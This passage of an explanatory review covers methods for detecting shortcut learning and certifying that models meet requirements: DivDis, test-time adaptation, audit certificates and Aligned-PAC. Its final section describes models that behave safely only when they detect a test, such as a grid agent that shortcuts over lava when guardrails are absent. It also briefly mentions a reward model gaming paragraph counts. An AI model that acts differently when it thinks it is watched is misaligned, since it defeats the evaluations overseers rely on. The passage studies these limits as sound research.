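Developers can also train on the edited inputs, but removing one shortcut can make a model worse on some inputs. Alavi explains this with a linear model. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels, and most cows in the training pictures stand on grass near a fence. The animal's shape counts for 1, the background for 2 and the fence for 1.5. Each feature adds its value if it points to the right animal and subtracts it otherwise, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Training on pictures with random backgrounds removes the background's contribution. For a cow on grass with no fence, where the missing fence points to a camel, the total then falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier gets the animal wrong.

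| Picture of a cow | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| On grass, with a fence | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| On grass, no fence | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| On sand, with a fence | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| On sand, no fence | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The classifier now misclassifies the cow on grass without a fence, because the grass had been making up for the missing fence. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as edits cover more shortcuts. The classifier gets every group right once the animal's shape outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so developers don't have to remove every shortcut. Experiments with deep networks showed the same pattern.

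Faulty edits are a more serious problem. Suppose an editing tool replaces the background of a cow picture and accidentally turns the cow into a camel, but the label stays "cow". A model that has to fit this example can't rely on the animal's shape. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, one such example among 1,000 reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the model had fitted it. A ridge penalty made the model more tolerant of such mistakes.

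### Training models to disagree

To design a stress test, someone first has to suspect a particular shortcut. Lee and colleagues look for ambiguities automatically by training several models that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model.

In their illustration, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One network has two output layers, called heads, which share everything before them. DivDis trains the heads together to minimise

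Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁·Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂·Σ B(fᵢ)

where L is a head's loss on the labelled data and I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. The last term, B, stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

If the heads were rewarded for disagreeing as often as possible, one head could use the same features as the other and simply give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two heads that respond to the same feature share one bit of information, whether their answers are identical or opposite. If one head responds to the animal and the other to the background, their mutual information is zero, because knowing one prediction doesn't help to predict the other.

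A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head with the most correct answers. A single picture of a cow on sand can be enough. Labelling pictures at random would take longer. If the heads disagree on 5% of the pictures, a person would need to label 20 on average to reach one on which they disagree.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. The training set showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels, was 82.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. Lee and colleagues also used the images of handwritten digits above cars and trucks, where ordinary networks use only the digits. On test images in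 which the digit no longer indicated the vehicle, DivDis was more than 75% accurate, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can fail to reveal an ambiguity for a similar reason. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. In one set of short Python problems, each model wrote ten programs per task, and all ten were indistinguishable in behaviour for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model. A developer who took agreement as a sign of a clear description would have been wrong about at least half of the tasks.

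But DivDis needs unlabelled pictures of cows on sand or camels on grass, because the animal head and the background head agree on all the others. If neither head has learned the intended solution, labels can only identify the better of two wrong ones. On a standard collection of face photographs, DivDis was 55.0% accurate on the group where it did worst. An earlier method reached 81.1% when developers used group labels to tune it, and 40.6% when they did not.

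### Choosing questions that separate the candidates

Sometimes nobody is available to label the disputed inputs. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new, unlabelled data, usually by changing some of its parameters so that its predictions become more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method on badly blurred photographs with five random seeds. The final objective values were nearly identical, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the best objective value had the second-worst accuracy.

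Shamsi and colleagues therefore keep several adapted versions of the model, encourage them to differ during adaptation and average their predictions. This improved accuracy by about two to three percentage points when the photographs arrived one at a time. Averaging protects against a single bad adaptation run, but it can't remove a shortcut that most of the versions share.

Khanzadeh and colleagues go further than choosing the best available candidate. They start with a set of possible rules that a network might have learned, all consistent with its answers on ordinary pictures. Their procedure repeats three steps:

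1. Find the smallest edit on which two remaining candidates predict different answers.
2. Make the edit and see what the network does.
3. Discard the candidates that predicted something else.

The procedure stops when no edit up to a chosen size separates the remaining candidates. If the original set included the network's true rule, that rule is still among them, and the other remaining candidates agree with it on every such edit. The researchers can then certify how the network would respond to edits of that size or smaller that they never tried.

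They audited 18 networks in this way on the pictures of coloured digits, using an average of 13.6 edits per picture. Random edits with the same stopping rule needed more than eight times as many. The certificate was correct whenever the network's true rule was among the candidates.

When the network's actual solution isn't among the candidates, the certificate can be false without any warning. Three of the networks had a separate route for reading the pointer, which none of the candidates included. All the candidates predicted that changing a particular internal value would have the same effect on the output, so the procedure had no reason to test that change. In these networks, the change had no effect. When the audit allowed changes to that value and edits up to the largest size tested, 97% of its certificates were false. Twenty extra tests chosen at random exposed 69% of these false certificates,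 which is a good reason to use part of any testing budget for tests where all the candidates predict the same result.

The same approach can decide between rewards that fit the data equally well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry a mug of coffee from human demonstrations. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but mostly ignores how close it comes to people. The demonstrations therefore misrepresent how much distance from people matters, and a standard method that starts from them wastes its first questions correcting the error.

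Merker and colleagues instead keep what the robot learned about the laptop, discard what it learned about the distance to people, and assume that an apple on the table is irrelevant. The robot then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ mainly in their distance to people, and explains what to focus on. In simulations where the robot asked few questions, this starting point did up to 30.8% better than the standard one. In a user study, the new starting point and the explanations each helped, and they worked best together.

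A comparison between a long answer with no correct points and a short one with several could also have corrected the reward model that learned to count paragraphs instead of correct points. But the robot chooses its questions from a list of features it receives in advance, so it can't ask about a feature that nobody listed.

### A population of requirements

Most of these methods look for one intended solution. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) instead propose describing what developers want as a large population of separate requirements. They ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same population. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of when success on training examples extends to new ones.

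They explain the need for it with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. People take slightly different positions on a wide road, so a model can always improve its score a little by predicting those positions better. Hazards are rare, so handling them badly hardly affects the average score. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a hazard that human drivers always avoid, and the loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to what the human did.

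| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on wide roads | 1.000 | 1.001 |
| Probability of hitting a hazard | 50% | 0.1% |
| Loss in hazards | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| Average loss | 0.99997 | 1.00090 |

Model A has the lower average loss, although it hits half of the hazards. Collecting more driving data in the same proportions would only confirm this ranking.

In Aligned-PAC, each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a source of data D and an acceptable threshold τ. One requirement might be an average imitation loss of at most 1.01 on ordinary roads, and another a collision rate of at most 1% in hazards. The aim is to find a model h that minimises

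P[ E ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

Here E is the average over examples x from D, and P is the probability over requirements drawn at random from the population. If the two driving requirements are equally likely, model A scores 0.5 and model B scores 0. Once a model meets the imitation threshold, further improvement on wide roads does not raise its score, so that improvement can't offset collisions.

Learning under several constraints is not new. What Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add is to treat the constraints as a sample, so that developers can hold some back just as they hold back examples. They define the misalignment gap as

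G(h) = R(h, population) − R(h, training)

where R is the average squared amount by which the model exceeds its thresholds, counting zero for each requirement it meets. If a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.2 on a tenth of the population, the gap is 0.1·0.2² = 0.004. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, because a model that fails both equally has a gap of zero.

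### Reweighting the requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua adjust the weight of each requirement during training, because minimising the plain average loss would again let gains on easy requirements hide failures on hard ones. They start with equal weights, train a model on the weighted average loss, and measure on fresh examples how far its loss on each requirement is above or below the threshold. They then multiply each requirement's weight by e^(η·v), where v is the amount above the threshold (negative if below) and η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

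Suppose a model is 0.4 above one threshold and 0.1 below another. With η = 1, weights of 50% each become 62% and 38%, so training the next model puts more emphasis on the requirement that the first one failed. The final system picks one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it.

This system will provably meet every training requirement with high probability if two strong assumptions hold. Some model must meet all the requirements by some margin, and each round of training must find a model that is nearly the best for the current weights. The guarantee also requires a very large number of rounds, each of which trains a model. For 100 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, it requires about 24,000 rounds, though fewer may be enough in practice.

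The guarantee also applies only to the average over the random choice of model. If half of the models never hit a hazard and the other half hit 1.8% of hazards, the system's collision rate is 0.9%, which meets a 1% limit even though half of its models exceed it.

### A certificate with numbers

Suppose developers have a finished model and want to certify that it violates at most a share ε of the requirements by more than a margin γ, with confidence 1 − δ. All losses must lie between 0 and 1. They draw n fresh requirements at random, test the model on k fresh examples for each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that these numbers are enough:

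k = ⌈ln 2/(2γ²)⌉

n = ⌈2·ln(1/δ)/ε⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they give k = 35 and n = 120, or 4,200 examples in all. The proof asks how likely a bad model is to pass:

1. Take a requirement that the model violates by more than 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 35 examples falls within the threshold with a probability of at most e^(−2·35·0.1²) = e^(−0.7), or just under one half. The test therefore detects the violation at least half the time.
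2. If the model violates more than 5% of the requirements this badly, a randomly drawn requirement exposes it with a probability of at least 0.05·0.5 = 0.025.
3. The chance that it passes all 120 is at most (1 − 0.025)¹²⁰, which is less than e^(−3), or about 0.0498.

The test doesn't have to give the right result for each requirement, so 35 examples are enough. Estimating the misalignment gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes far more data. The simplest method in the paper uses 14,023 fresh requirements and about 561,000 examples.

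The cost of the certificate depends on how strict it has to be:

| Share of requirements violated | Margin | Fresh requirements | Examples for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 120 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 120 | 3,466 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 5,992 | 3,466 |

A margin of 0.1 is far too large for some requirements. With a collision limit of 1%, it allows the car to hit 11% of hazards. The last row would suit driving better, but it takes almost 21 million examples and nearly 6,000 requirements.

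The 95% confidence means that a bad model passes at most 5% of the time, not that a model that has passed is 95% likely to be good. If developers test 20 bad models, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even if they use fresh requirements for each test. Reusing the requirements to improve the model would invalidate the certificate.

Good models can also fail a test by chance. If a model's true loss is exactly at a threshold, its measured loss will exceed that threshold in many samples of 35 examples. The same inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing all 120 tests only if the model's true losses are at least about 0.33 below every threshold. Ten times as many examples would reduce this margin to about 0.11.

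### What the certificate leaves open

The guarantee applies only to the population of requirements that the developers chose. If no driving requirement mentions ice, the certificate provides no evidence about driving on ice. The guarantee also depends on how likely each requirement is to be drawn. If avoiding hazards is one of 100 equally likely requirements, a model can fail it completely and still violate only 1% of the population, and 120 random draws have a 30% chance of never including it. Developers would do better to test such a requirement separately every time.

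Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and search for missing ones. They recognise that the agent might have the same blind spots as the model, and that thousands of near-duplicate requirements would add little.

They also do not establish when a model that meets its training requirements will meet new ones. The reweighting theorem covers only the training requirements, and the certificate is a check on a finished model, not a way to predict whether training will produce one that passes. Holding back requirements therefore detects a failure to generalise but doesn't prevent it.

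### Models that respond to being tested

A test is informative about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses models whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are being tested. Any test includes a finite number of interactions. If two models behave identically in all of them but differently elsewhere, they produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a model is one of those that would pass, which may include one that follows the rules only when it detects a test.

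Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a small grid containing lava and a bridge. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails, but in use they are missing half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a dangerous shortcut when it doesn't. A third needs the guardrails to find its way. All three look equally safe when tested, so we can't tell from the tests whether an agent has a different aim or is just fragile.

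Removing the guardrails in some tests would expose this difference, but another model might respond to a sign of testing that nobody has thought of. The certificate for requirements has the same weakness, because it covers inputs from the sources used in the test. It doesn't extend to real use if those inputs contain signs of testing that real ones lack.

Like the impossibility theorem for honest reporting, the result depends on such pairs of models being possible and doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce the dangerous one. Behavioural tests still find failures and measure reliability under the tested conditions, so Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that they are useless. Realistic tests reduce the problem, because the less information a model has for telling a test from real use, the less its behaviour can differ between them. Evidence from a model's internal activity could help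 too, but researchers would first have to show that it reflects how the model behaves outside the tests.
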